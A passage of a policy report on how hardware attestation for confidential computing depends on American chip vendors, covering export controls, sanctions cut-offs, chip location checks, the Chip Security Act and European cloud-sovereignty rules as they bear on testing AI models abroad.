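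Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, and BIS can add more countries. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that recipients with American headquarters are exempt if they report monthly. A Singaporean operator therefore needs a licence, while an American competitor in the same city that reports monthly does not.

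BIS put the rule into force before asking for public comments. WilmerHale doubts that BIS had the authority to do so, because the agency had earlier supported a bill that would have given it power over remote access. A court might agree, but meanwhile an operator that wants more American chips has to comply.

### What a running enclave keeps needing

An enclave that is already running can continue without its vendor's permission, but checking it requires recent verification data.

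| What the owner or relying party needs | From whom | How long the last copy is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Device certificate | Chip vendor | Years, but a new chip needs a new one |
| Intel's table of acceptable firmware versions | Intel | 30 days |
| Revocation status for NVIDIA's certificates | NVIDIA | About 24 hours |
| Reference values for NVIDIA's firmware and drivers | NVIDIA | Until the owner installs a new version or the signing certificate expires |
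| An online verdict on an attestation | NVIDIA, Microsoft or another checking service | One check |
| Firmware fixes | Chip vendor, usually through the server's maker | Until the next flaw |
| The cloud account | Cloud operator | Until the operator closes it |

The 30-day figure comes from a reading of Intel's TDX guide by jun_kimura_dc, a customer on Intel's support forum. The period starts on the day of the download. He wrote to Intel because a certificate it uses to sign these tables was about to expire, in May 2025. Intel issued a new one, and his service continued. His service depended on Intel renewing the certificate by a fixed date, even though nobody had cut him off.

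NVIDIA's interval is much shorter. A sample reply in its *API Documentation* reports a certificate as good on 11 September 2024 and gives the next update as 24 hours later. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists expired certificates and missing reference values among the reasons a check fails.

Customers can check NVIDIA's attestations on their own computers instead of using its online service, but this only partly removes their dependence on NVIDIA. Intel, whose own checking service also handles NVIDIA processors, explains that a local check still fetches the reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA. NVIDIA also gave notice that from 15 August 2025 customers would need an account and a key to use any of these services. If NVIDIA carried this out, it can refuse a particular customer more easily than it could with anonymous requests.

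### If the vendors cut off a country

Suppose the United States forbids all supply to the country where the evaluation institute from the earlier example works, and the vendors and cloud operators obey at once. The institute rents machines from an American cloud and owns a server in its own building that has Intel processors and NVIDIA graphics processors.

| Time | Rented machines | The institute's own server |
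|---|---|---|
| First day | The operator closes the account and the machines stop | The server runs and its Intel attestation still passes. NVIDIA's online service refuses to answer, and within 24 hours the saved revocation status expires, so a strict check of the graphics processors fails. A newly bought server cannot get certificates. |
| After a month | Gone | Intel's tables have expired, so a strict check of the central processors fails too |
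| After the next published flaw | Gone | The server stays vulnerable. Relying parties elsewhere begin to reject it, some at once and others up to a year later. |

The month is a maximum. An institute that refreshes its copies every week would have between 23 and 30 days left at the cut-off, while one that last refreshed them four weeks earlier would have two days.

Intel publishes an "early" version of its tables, which takes account of a flaw soon after its disclosure, and a "standard" version, which does so about 12 months later to give owners time to update. A relying party that uses the standard version would go on accepting the institute's server for most of that year, although attackers would have known about the flaw from the start. Intel also has owners of servers with several processors register them again as part of recovering from a flaw. Without that step, such a server might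 never get a certificate for the repaired firmware, even if the institute obtained the firmware from someone else.

Relying parties could soften the first two stages by accepting expired tables, which Intel's verification library reports separately from a bad signature. They would then not learn of keys revoked since the cut-off, which is tolerable for a few weeks but less so for a year.

The tables are also public, signed files. A developer in a country that is not cut off can download fresh ones and use them to check the institute's server, or email copies to the institute. The export regulations generally exempt information that a company publishes to everyone, so Intel might lawfully keep its tables available to a restricted country, though sanctions could still forbid it to provide a service there. Copying would be harder with NVIDIA because of its accounts and because its revocation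 replies expire after 24 hours.

NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, a product for customers with no internet connection. It keeps reference values and revocation data on the customer's premises and is meant partly for sites with strict data sovereignty rules. Customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to get it, and NVIDIA presumably still signs the data, so it protects better against a broken network link than against an embargo.

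The cloud account is by far the weakest point in this timeline, and the institute can avoid it by owning the server. This gives it between a day and a month of full checking, and perhaps a year of tolerable use if relying parties are lenient.

Intel's withdrawal from Russia is the closest real case. Intel suspended shipments to Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and Russian users could no longer download its drivers. By January 2023 the downloads worked again. Intel told PCMag that access to driver updates was part of its warranty obligations and that it still complied with sanctions. A vendor may thus at first cut off more than the law requires, then decide that it owes existing owners some maintenance.

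### Three cut-offs in 2025

In February 2025 President Trump ordered sanctions over the International Criminal Court's investigations of Israel, and OFAC listed the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider. Microsoft said it had been in contact with the court since February, throughout the process that led to the "disconnection of its sanctioned official", and had never stopped or suspended its services to the court itself. Both versions agree that Khan lost his email account, but they leave it unclear who disconnected it.

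The court apparently had notice, since it and Microsoft had some time to discuss what to do. Khan could appeal only to OFAC or an American court, and neither could restore a mailbox quickly. In April, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had promised to contest in court any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. That promise does little to help someone in Khan's position, because sanctions forbid all Americans to serve a listed person, so the government never has to send Microsoft an order.

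Nayara Energy had much less warning. The Indian oil refiner is 49 percent owned by Russia's Rosneft, and the European Union sanctioned it on 18 July 2025. Four days later its staff lost access to Outlook and Teams. Nayara said that Microsoft, acting without notice on its own reading of European sanctions, had locked the company out of data and tools it had paid for. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, and by 30 July Microsoft had restored the service. Microsoft said only that it had restored the service and was talking to the EU about continuing it.

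An American company cut off Nayara, an Indian refiner, because of EU sanctions, leaving it without email for eight days. India does not enforce EU sanctions, and the United States had not sanctioned Nayara. Nayara's lawsuit seems to have helped, but the court never had to rule. An institute cut off in the middle of a test would lose the test, and might also lose any questions or results it had left with the operator.

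In the third case, BIS wrote to Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens in late May 2025 to tell them that they needed a licence to supply China with the software that chip designers depend on. Cadence disclosed that it received its letter on 23 May, and Synopsys received one on 29 May. Synopsys withdrew its financial forecasts and, according to Reuters, told its staff in China to halt sales and services. On 2 July BIS cancelled the restrictions as part of a trade deal between the US and Chinese governments, and Siemens said it had restored full access.

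Such a letter takes effect when the company receives it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS from the usual public consultation requirements and from most ordinary routes to court review. Chinese chip designers therefore had no notice and no appeal. They regained the software after about six weeks because their government had something to bargain with. As with attestation, customers of design software still need the supplier after they buy it.

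Europeans disagree about how much to worry. The Atlantic Council paper *Sovereignty without borders* (DFRLab, 2026) reports on a June 2026 workshop where some participants talked of an American "kill switch". Others replied that governments had removed individual countries from SWIFT, the banks' messaging network, without the whole system collapsing, and that the cloud was probably no more fragile. That is a reasonable answer for the countries that keep their access, but it does not address the harm to a country that is removed.

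### Checking where a chip is

American officials have trouble enforcing chip controls once the chips are abroad. Ansari observes that the controls depend on somebody being able to detect a chip's diversion through a third country, but provide no way to do so. Attestation offers one, because a chip's device key can identify it remotely.

In the usual proposal for checking a chip's location, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs and sends back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after one millisecond, the signal has travelled at most 200 kilometres in total, so the chip is within 100 kilometres of the server. The signature prevents a nearer computer from answering on the chip's behalf. Network delays make a chip look further away than it is, but never closer. A smuggler who had extracted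 the chip's key, as researchers have done with Intel chips, could still answer from a permitted country while the chip worked in a forbidden one.

NVIDIA's version is a service called Fleet Intelligence. A program on the customer's server collects measurements that the graphics processors have signed with their attestation keys. NVIDIA says that its online attestation service then checks these measurements daily or on demand. Relying parties use the same service to check enclaves. The system determines location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles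 at best. That is precise enough to distinguish Singapore from Shanghai, but not one building from the next.

NVIDIA announced its Fleet Intelligence software in December 2025 as an optional service that customers would install themselves. It said that the software could read data from the chips but not change them, and that it would publish the code of the program that runs on the customer's server. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips) outside the United States, so that they could verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. It said that the service already covered more than 100,000 processors, but gave no start date for the requirement.

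The attestation part works only on NVIDIA's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. It does not work on Hopper chips such as the H200, the most advanced chip the US government has let NVIDIA sell to China.

Such checks could also help relying parties, such as the developer that allowed its weights to run only in Ireland. A signed, timed reply would give that developer better evidence than the operator's word. The evidence would be better still if the developer could send the random number from a server it chose, because customers of NVIDIA's service rely on NVIDIA for both the signature and the verdict.

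### The Chip Security Act and sales to China

Congress may make some kind of location check compulsory. The Chip Security Act was introduced in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*). The Senate added it and two other bills on chip exports to its version of the annual defence bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). Citing people familiar with the talks, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the last committee chairman whose consent the sponsors needed had agreed in early December to keep all three bills in the final text. The Act was then likely to become law, but both chambers still had to pass the defence bill and the President had to sign it.

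The Chip Security Act may demand less than its critics fear. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the March committee text, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad. Commerce chooses the mechanism, which can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits of the buyer's premises. Rehman, who says she has no legal background, objects that a smuggler could prepare for periodic audits and that inspectors should come at random. The choice matters to foreign relying parties because audits would not affect attestation, while new firmware on every exported chip would add to the trusted computing base of every enclave that uses one.

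Industry statements conflict on whether chip tracking is feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called tracking requirements untested and "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said in November that NVIDIA's staff had privately told him the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment, but its announcement later that month supports Foster's account.

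Chips for China come under separate terms. Since January 2026 BIS has considered licences for chips about as powerful as the H200 case by case. The seller has to certify, among other things, that the sale will not delay American orders, that its total shipments of the product to China will stay below half of its shipments to American customers, and that the buyer has procedures to prevent unauthorised remote use. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips before they are shipped to China. None of these conditions involves attestation, but a Chinese buyer might well wonder whether a chip made in Taiwan was altered while it was in the American laboratory.

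Eastland reports that NVIDIA made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October, and that it has since stopped selling H200s under licence. Another of the three bills, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would block sales of Blackwell-level chips to China for at least 18 months.

### China's summons of NVIDIA

On 31 July 2025, two weeks after Washington had agreed to let NVIDIA resume sales of its H20 chip to China, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged back-door risks in the chip and provide supporting documents. The regulator published no evidence of a back door, but cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. It also said unnamed American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

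NVIDIA replied the same day that its chips had no back doors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, published a longer denial. He also opposed the American proposals, arguing that a hidden control in a chip would help hackers and hostile governments. He distinguished such controls from optional software features that the user controls, such as remote tracking of a lost phone.

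Chinese officials then discouraged purchases. Bloomberg reported in August that they had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work, and The Information reported that NVIDIA had told suppliers to stop work on it. In September the *Financial Times* reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another NVIDIA chip made for China. There were still $2.4 billion in sales in 2026.

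It is hard to tell how much of this was fear of back doors. Beijing also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips and was negotiating with Washington over trade, and the accusation could help with both. But the American proposals were real, and one of them, the Chip Security Act, had been before Congress since May.

Later events partly supported both sides. In December, in the post announcing the monitoring service, NVIDIA repeated that its chips had no hardware tracking, kill switches or back doors. Within 16 months of the summons, NVIDIA was requiring some foreign customers to install software that locates chips. Its denial about the hardware can be true, but Reber's distinction no longer protects a non-American neocloud, because its operator must install the software.

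### Whether enforcement costs trust

A customer who relies on an attestation wants the vendor to be neutral. If the vendor uses the same keys and checking service to help BIS audit that customer, it is also working for one of the interested governments. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objects on technical grounds that compulsory location functions would create new weaknesses in chips that American allies depend on.

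Supporters of location checks reply that a published function with a narrow purpose is quite different from a hidden one. A chip's signed reply to a random number reveals roughly where the chip is, but not the model, the questions or the answers, and it does not help anyone forge a measurement. Experts can read the published code and see what leaves the server. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, argues that such checks protect privacy and would let BIS approve more exports, because without them it must choose between broad bans and widespread smuggling. A government that wanted secret access would also gain little by announcing a different function in an Act of Congress.

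This reply is right about confidentiality and integrity. The Chip Security Act does not change whether a vendor could be compelled to certify a false device key, and a location check makes the false certificate no easier to issue. If anything, regular audits that match chips to places would produce a chip inventory that helps a developer spot an invented identifier.

The reply is weaker on availability. Customers can read what the published function does today, but the government that requires it can change the requirement. Once BIS relies on attestation, it has a reason to ask NVIDIA to withhold reference values or verdicts from chips found in prohibited locations. Those chips would still compute, but they would be useless to a careful relying party. Nobody has announced such a plan. Ansari surveys designs that would go much further, including a usage allowance inside the chip that runs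 down with each computation until someone authorises more. He rates on-chip metering as still needing research. A customer with a metered chip would depend continually on whoever issues the licence, even if the designers had published the mechanism.

The function's location would also matter. Fleet Intelligence runs on the host server, outside any enclave, and NVIDIA says it only reads data. An owner willing to break the terms of sale can delete Fleet Intelligence, but could not delete signed firmware inside the chip.

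In 1998 Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and foreign manufacturers responded with satellites advertised as free of American components. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion article by a former congressman who voted for the 1998 law, cites this as a reason to oppose the Chip Security Act and its accompanying bills. He adds that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

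The satellite case is fair evidence that buyers will pay to avoid a supplier whose government can interrupt them. It is weaker evidence about attestation, because the 1998 law restricted sales and put nothing inside the satellites. Huawei's growth also has a simpler explanation: Chinese companies could not buy NVIDIA's best chips, and their government discouraged them from buying the others. A better test would be the effect on trust in countries that can still buy freely, such as Singapore or Brazil, but the rules that affect them are only a few weeks old.

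## How governments have judged enclaves run on foreign hardware

Several European governments have had to decide whether to trust enclaves, mostly when choosing where to keep health records, tax files and the systems of essential services. Their published decisions concern data and barely cover AI models. The French, Swiss and German authorities considered much the same American processors and clouds. France rejected enclaves as a safeguard against foreign law, the Swiss cybersecurity centre recommended them, and Germany wrote health rules under which an American cloud can qualify.

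### Why France found enclaves insufficient

ANSSI judged enclaves too weak against a hostile administrator, and concluded in its October 2025 paper that they also do not meet the foreign-law requirements in section 19.6 of SecNumCloud 3.2, its certification scheme for clouds.

The technical case rests partly on the gaps in start-up checks and on the vendors' exclusion of coerced suppliers from their threat model. ANSSI also stresses how much work the customer must do. An ordinary operating system trusts the hardware beneath it. In a confidential virtual machine, the host imitates some of that hardware, such as disks and network cards, so a hostile host can attack through drivers that were not written to resist it. The customer has to harden the whole system and attest all of it before releasing the keys, and ANSSI found no mature software that joins these steps. It judged that the technology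 has too many known vulnerabilities to protect against an active attacker. TEE.fail, which appeared later the same month, strengthened that judgement.

The legal case is separate, and better engineering would not resolve it. Vincent Strubel, ANSSI's director general, explained it under oath to a parliamentary inquiry on 30 April 2026 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 35*, 2026). A cloud that processes encrypted data normally needs the key, so its operator can read the data. Enclaves aim to prevent this, he said, but they are not yet reliable or widely usable enough, so customers must still trust the operator. SecNumCloud therefore relies on the operator to protect the data from everyone else, rather than trying to protect it from the operator, and requires the operator to be European.

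ANSSI still tells customers to turn on confidential virtual machines wherever a cloud offers them. Even without attestation, it considers them a net benefit in most cases, because they make it harder for another customer to spy through shared hardware, for malware with high privileges to read memory, or for a thief to recover data from memory chips. It also encourages customers with very sensitive data to use enclaves on dedicated machines they already control, but it does not consider an enclave a substitute for a trustworthy host.

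### Section 19.6 and the S3NS cloud

Section 19.6 is mostly about who owns and runs the provider. *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques* (Richard, 2025), a French senator's report, lists the criteria, using data from ANSSI. The provider must have its head office in the EU, and most of its administration and maintenance must take place in Europe. No single non-European entity may hold more than 24 percent of its capital and voting rights, and non-European holders together may not exceed 39 percent. Two American investors with 20 percent each would be within the individual limit but over the collective one. An American cloud company fails these criteria however good its encryption is, so an enclave alone could not satisfy the section.

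These criteria matter most for sensitive public data. A 2024 law requires French central government bodies to protect such data from access by non-EU authorities. In December 2025, the Conseil d'État, which advises the government on draft decrees, was still examining the decree that sets out the law's details. Strubel said companies the state classes as vital must use a SecNumCloud provider for any critical system they put in a cloud.

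In December 2025 S3NS, a joint venture between the French defence company Thales and Google Cloud, became the first "hybrid" provider to qualify, Techzine reports. A European company runs the service on Google's technology. According to Strubel, the technology suppliers behind a qualified cloud have no access to customers' data and no part in its daily operation, so they cannot switch it off. Google's updates arrive continuously, and French staff with access to the source code can inspect and test each one before it is installed. Strubel conceded that reading code does not reveal every flaw, but said Google's updates get far closer scrutiny at S3NS than Microsoft's do on the computers of French ministries, which install them almost automatically.

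S3NS does not solve the problem of a long embargo. Strubel told the inquiry that nobody has an answer to a general cut-off from American or Chinese technology, and that without updates Europe would soon be in an untenable position. The same is true of clouds that advertise themselves as free of Google or Microsoft, because every SecNumCloud service contains some non-European software.

### The American processor underneath

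SecNumCloud covers about 1,200 points but does not certify the processor. Critics say this leaves the foundation of every "sovereign" cloud in American hands. Aurélien Francillon, a security researcher at the French institute EURECOM, confirmed to Techzine that the scheme does not directly require providers to prevent back doors in firmware. He thinks the remaining risk is manageable because a back door is of little use to an attacker outside the system. SecNumCloud requires isolated management systems and a segmented network, and an attacker would have to get past both to reach the chip.

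John Goodacre, the computer architect who has warned about Intel's Management Engine, replies that the engine could get traffic past a firewall. The engine shares the server's network address, so a firewall cannot distinguish its traffic from the server's own. An encrypted connection from the engine to a spy's computer would look like ordinary web traffic.

Goodacre's point holds for a firewall that tries to recognise suspicious traffic. It is much weaker for one that allows connections only to a short list of known destinations, since it does not need to know which part of the server is connecting. Many servers inside a cloud can work with such a list, but those that serve the public cannot. A subtler back door would not need its own connection. If a processor produced predictable random numbers, as Dual_EC could, a spy could decrypt traffic that the cloud was supposed to send. Francillon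 is probably right about most attackers and most servers, but his argument is weakest against a state that has the vendor's help. Techzine notes that this is where he and Goodacre really differ.

S3NS is well defended against one form of compelled signing. Its customers rely on a French company and French auditors rather than on a signature from Intel or AMD, so a false device certificate would be of little use. To send a customer to an impostor, the United States would need help inside a network that French staff run.

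Strubel explains that France bars some suppliers from 5G networks because they have to intervene directly in the running network, whereas a European company can operate foreign cloud technology by itself. An ordinary server resembles the cloud case because its processor needs little from Intel after the sale except updates. An enclave is closer to the 5G case because each attestation depends on certificates and verification data that the vendor continues to issue. By France's reasoning, a cloud operator that asked its customers to rely on attestation would give the American vendor a continuing role that S3NS was designed to remove.

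### Microsoft's testimony to the French Senate

On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public purchasing questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, and Pierre Lagarde, its technical director for the public sector. A senator asked Carniaux whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without France's explicit agreement. According to PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access*, Carniaux said he could not. He added that it had never happened. ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* quotes the company's representatives as saying Microsoft provides the data if compelled.

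The testimony concerns a legal duty and adds little to what the CLOUD Act already says, since any American company would have had to give much the same answer. It does establish that Microsoft would not promise, on oath, to resist a lawful American order on a French customer's behalf. A relying party would need that promise if the order went further than stored data. Carniaux did not concede that Microsoft could read data inside an enclave, or that it would break into one if ordered.

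The inquiry applied this to France's national health data platform, which has used Microsoft's cloud, Azure, since its creation in 2019. Its summary report, the Sénat's *L'urgence d'agir pour éviter la sortie de route*, calls the choice a clear error, if not a political fault. The health ministry had said that only Microsoft met all its requirements. Documents given to the inquiry suggested that a French alternative met the security requirements but would have cost more and taken five to eight months longer. Microsoft was supposed to be a two-year stopgap but was still hosting the platform six years later. The inquiry recommended moving the platform as soon as possible to a host immune to foreign law, and gave no weight to better encryption on Azure.

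### Personal data in the EU, Germany and Switzerland

The test in European data protection law is narrower than SecNumCloud's. Personal data sent abroad must remain as well protected as at home. In July 2020 the EU's Court of Justice struck down an agreement on transfers to the United States because American surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, then issued recommendations on technical measures that might make up for such a law. In the final version, of June 2021, the board considered a cloud provider abroad that needs the data unencrypted to do its work. It said it could not envisage an effective technical measure, given the state of the art, where the foreign state's powers go beyond what is necessary and proportionate. Encryption on disk and in transit is not enough if the provider holds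 the keys.

The board left room for new technology that would let a provider process data without being able to read it. Enclaves probably do not meet its test today against a state that can compel the operator, though they come closer than ordinary encryption does. Supporters can argue that enclaves qualify because the data is readable only inside the processor and the operator never holds the key. But the board accepts encryption only if it can withstand the foreign authorities with the resources they have, the software has no known vulnerabilities, and the keys stay under the control of the European exporter or someone it trusts in a suitable jurisdiction. With an enclave on American soil, the decryption key is inside a chip whose vendor and operator both answer to the foreign state. After the interposer attacks, it would be hard to claim that the state could not get at the key.

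For American companies the question is less pressing than it was in 2021. In July 2023 the European Commission approved the Data Privacy Framework, which lets American companies that certify themselves receive personal data without extra technical measures. Richard lists Microsoft, Google and Amazon among them. In September 2025 the EU's General Court rejected a challenge to the framework by Philippe Latombe, the French deputy who later chaired the inquiry that questioned Strubel. If a court overturned the framework, the board's 2021 position would matter again.

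Germany regulates health data in the cloud mainly through location and audit. Section 393 of the fifth book of its Social Code, added in 2024, allows processing in the EU, a few countries treated as equivalent, or a country whose data protection the European Commission has approved. The company that processes the data must have an establishment in Germany. The cloud service also needs an audit report under C5, a catalogue of security criteria from Germany's federal cybersecurity office. C5 requires providers to disclose which jurisdictions they fall under and how they handle government demands, but their answers do not disqualify them. An American company with a German subsidiary can therefore host data that France would reserve for European-owned providers.

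Germany goes further for its national electronic patient record. Operators must meet legal conditions, and the technical specification also requires the system to process records in a trusted execution environment that shuts out the operator's own staff by technical means. No EU company sells a widely used server processor that supports hardware enclaves, so an operator that uses one to meet the requirement normally relies on an American vendor.

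Switzerland's NCSC was the most favourable of the authorities. In its May 2025 brief, it saw no technical security reason to avoid enclaves and said that organisations should adopt them for security-critical applications where possible and affordable. It counted enclaves as a contribution to digital sovereignty because they reduce the need to trust a foreign cloud, and it described many of the known attacks as still theoretical.

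The Swiss NCSC and ANSSI disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The NCSC's brief compares an enclave with the same cloud without one, and ANSSI agrees that the enclave is usually better. ANSSI also considers whether an enclave makes an untrusted cloud acceptable. The brief addresses this only when it dismisses collusion between operator and vendor as extremely difficult. Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail all came out after the brief, and each lets an operator attack without the vendor's help, so the brief's point about collusion no longer covers the most likely case.

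### The Cloud and AI Development Act

On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act, which would apply some of the French approach across the EU. The Commission says it is concerned about a shortage of data centres in Europe and dependence on a few foreign cloud providers, according to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026). European providers held only about 29 percent of the European market in 2017, and their share has fallen since. Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* outlines the proposal's four levels of assurance for cloud and AI services that public bodies buy.

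| Level | What it requires | Open to the large American clouds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure located in the EU | Yes |
| 2 | Demonstrated independence from third countries | Yes |
| 3 | EU ownership, control and staff | No |
| 4 | Full transparency and control of the supply chain, with no interference from third countries | No |

The right-hand column follows William Fry's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans*. The law firm says that most public-sector demand is at the two lower levels, so the Act would exclude American companies mainly at the top. Level 2 seems inconsistent with its description, since an American company that meets it would still be subject to the CLOUD Act. Presumably the provider must show separate operations rather than separate ownership.

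Strubel warned against this kind of grading a few weeks before the proposal appeared. He told the hearing, in discussing the Commission's earlier scoring scheme, the Cloud Sovereignty Framework, that exposure to foreign law is binary, so a provider can earn a good total score on other criteria and remain fully exposed. He would use scores to measure a customer's dependence, and certification to ensure that the main risks are covered. The Act's upper levels partly meet his objection because they make ownership a requirement instead of one item in a total score.

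Whether the Act covers processors depends on how "control of the supply chain" is interpreted at level 4. A literal reading would exclude any cloud that runs on Intel, AMD or NVIDIA chips, so almost no cloud would qualify for now. A looser reading would require the provider to know where its chips come from and to show that no foreign supplier can interfere with the service. S3NS could perhaps argue that most of its system meets this test. The summaries describe levels 1 to 3 as concerning the provider and its premises. The Commission dealt with semiconductors mainly in a companion proposal, the Chips Act 2.0, which aims to strengthen European chip production and would not certify American processors as safe.

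The Act was still a proposal on 3 August 2026, when Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* (2026) appeared. Before it can become law, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must agree on the text as equals under the ordinary legislative procedure, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). That usually takes more than a year.

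### The charge of protectionism

American trade associations described an earlier attempt to extend the French criteria to the EU as a threat to American economic interests and national security. In 2023 France, with support from the German and Italian economy ministers, got a "high+" level modelled on SecNumCloud into a draft of the EU's cloud certification scheme. By April 2024 the draft no longer included it. Richard says that Germany changed its mind after Amazon announced an investment of €7.8 billion in a "sovereign" cloud there. Amazon had announced the cloud in October 2023 but gave that figure only in May 2024, after the level had been dropped, so the money can be only part of the explanation.

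Richard raised several objections to a French bill that would have required immunity from foreign law for all public data in the cloud. France and the United States both belong to the World Trade Organization's agreement on government procurement, which forbids discrimination by nationality unless there is an overriding reason. ANSSI told her that much public data is of little interest to a foreign power, so it was hard to justify excluding American companies from hosting it. SecNumCloud services also cost 25 to 40 percent more than uncertified ones from the same provider. France's competition authority feared that the cost of certification would shut out new European companies, which the rule was supposed to help. The Senate's law committee restricted the bill to sensitive data, exempted towns with fewer than 30,000 people and delayed its start until 2030.

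Such rules can also make systems less secure. According to Strubel, about 50,000 software flaws become public each year, and attackers exploit a third of them on the day of publication. If a provider's staff examine every update before installing it, customers remain exposed until they finish. Smaller European companies may also have fewer people looking for intruders than Google or Microsoft, and a town that cannot afford a certified cloud may keep its data on its own old server.

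Strubel answers that depending on one dominant supplier is also a security risk. Just before the 2024 Paris Olympics, a faulty update to the market-leading security product paralysed millions of computers worldwide, and he attributes the milder effect in France partly to its more varied software. He denies that ANSSI favours French products in its judgements, and the certificate for a cloud that relies heavily on Google technology supports his denial. He also refuses to sort countries into friends and enemies. Technology choices last 20 or 30 years, he says, so a state should look at what power others have over it without guessing whether they will use it.

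The Commission's Act is more open to the charge of protectionism than SecNumCloud is. The Act openly aims to strengthen European industry, and it would let buyers award up to 15 points out of 120 for "Union added value", although its recitals say this should not be decisive. SecNumCloud's Section 19.6 excludes American owners because of their exposure to American law, which Microsoft itself has acknowledged. The section would still be disproportionate if governments applied it to everything.

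### From stored data to model weights

These decisions do not apply neatly to AI models because the owner and the host switch countries. A French ministry that distrusts American law can move its files to a French operator. In the earlier example, an American developer owns the weights and a foreign government wants access to them. If the evaluation institute were French and ran its test on S3NS, its questions would be well protected from the American government. But the developer would then be in the ministry's position, with its most valuable asset on machines whose operator must obey the French state. If the developer followed ANSSI's advice to customers who distrust their host, it would keep the weights at home.

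France sensibly distinguishes between more and less sensitive data, and that distinction is also a reason not to share weights. A frontier model would be among the files foreign intelligence services most want, and a single theft would take the whole model, whereas a patient record is one of millions. For an older model, or one whose weights the developer plans to publish anyway, ANSSI's view of enclaves as a useful extra layer might be enough to justify a test abroad.

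European hosting would not guarantee access to a model either. William Fry links the abrupt suspension of a leading American AI model to a step the US Commerce Department took on 12 June 2026, nine days after the Commission's proposal. A level 4 cloud could not have kept that model available without a copy of the weights. Even if encrypted weights were already on European machines, the developer would normally release the key only after checking each new enclave, so an order to stop releasing keys would end the service.

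The European rules are even less useful to a government that wants to know whether a foreign developer is keeping a promise. They cover who can read data or withdraw a service, and they depend on the state being able to inspect and punish the operator. SecNumCloud works because ANSSI can examine S3NS on French territory and revoke its certificate. A government that relies on a signed report from a machine in a rival's data centre can do neither, so SecNumCloud is not a precedent for accepting such a report. The Swiss recommendation is not a precedent either, because it covers customers protecting their own data and does not address whether to believe a claim that someone else has an interest in faking.

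## What evaluators and rival developers would be relying on

American control of the hardware matters more or less to an evaluator or rival developer depending on whose secret is inside the enclave and whether the US government could get it more easily another way.

Suppose a state wants a secret and has probability *q* of obtaining it through the enclave and probability *p* of obtaining it by other means, such as an order to the owner or a computer intrusion. If the two chances are independent, putting the secret in the enclave adds *q*(1 − *p*) to the state's chance of success. With *q* at 10 percent, the enclave adds 1 percentage point if *p* is 90 percent, but 9 points if *p* is 10 percent. Nobody can measure these probabilities, but differences in *p* explain why the same enclave can be nearly harmless to an American company and a serious risk to a foreign one. The formula also applies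 to deception, with *p* as the chance of fooling the relying party by other means.

### A foreign evaluator tests an American model

In the earlier example, an institute abroad tests an American developer's model on a rented American cloud. The US government has little reason to attack the enclave for the weights, because it can ask, press or order the developer to hand them over. It also has working relationships with the largest companies. NIST reports that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) worked with OpenAI and Anthropic, in partnership with the UK AI Security Institute, to find security flaws in the companies' systems. That work may not have involved a copy of any weights, but a government that wanted one would start with those relationships.

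The institute's tests are more exposed than the weights. A government's questions about weapons or cyberattacks can reveal which threats it takes seriously and where its own networks are weak. The US government has other ways to get the tests, since surveillance law lets it target a foreign public body's communications, and a close ally might share the tests anyway. The enclave therefore adds more risk for a country that doesn't share intelligence with the United States. Even for such a country, most safety tests don't interest an intelligence agency, and the institute can keep the few that draw on classified material out of the enclave.

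A false result would harm the institute and everyone who relies on its verdict. The developer has an obvious motive to produce one, and the US government might too if the test decided whether an American company could sell abroad. But neither would need to forge an attestation. The developer could submit a version of the model with extra safety training and get a genuine attestation for it. The institute has to establish that the model it tested is the one customers get, a problem that ordinary testing also has.

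### Pilots on American hardware

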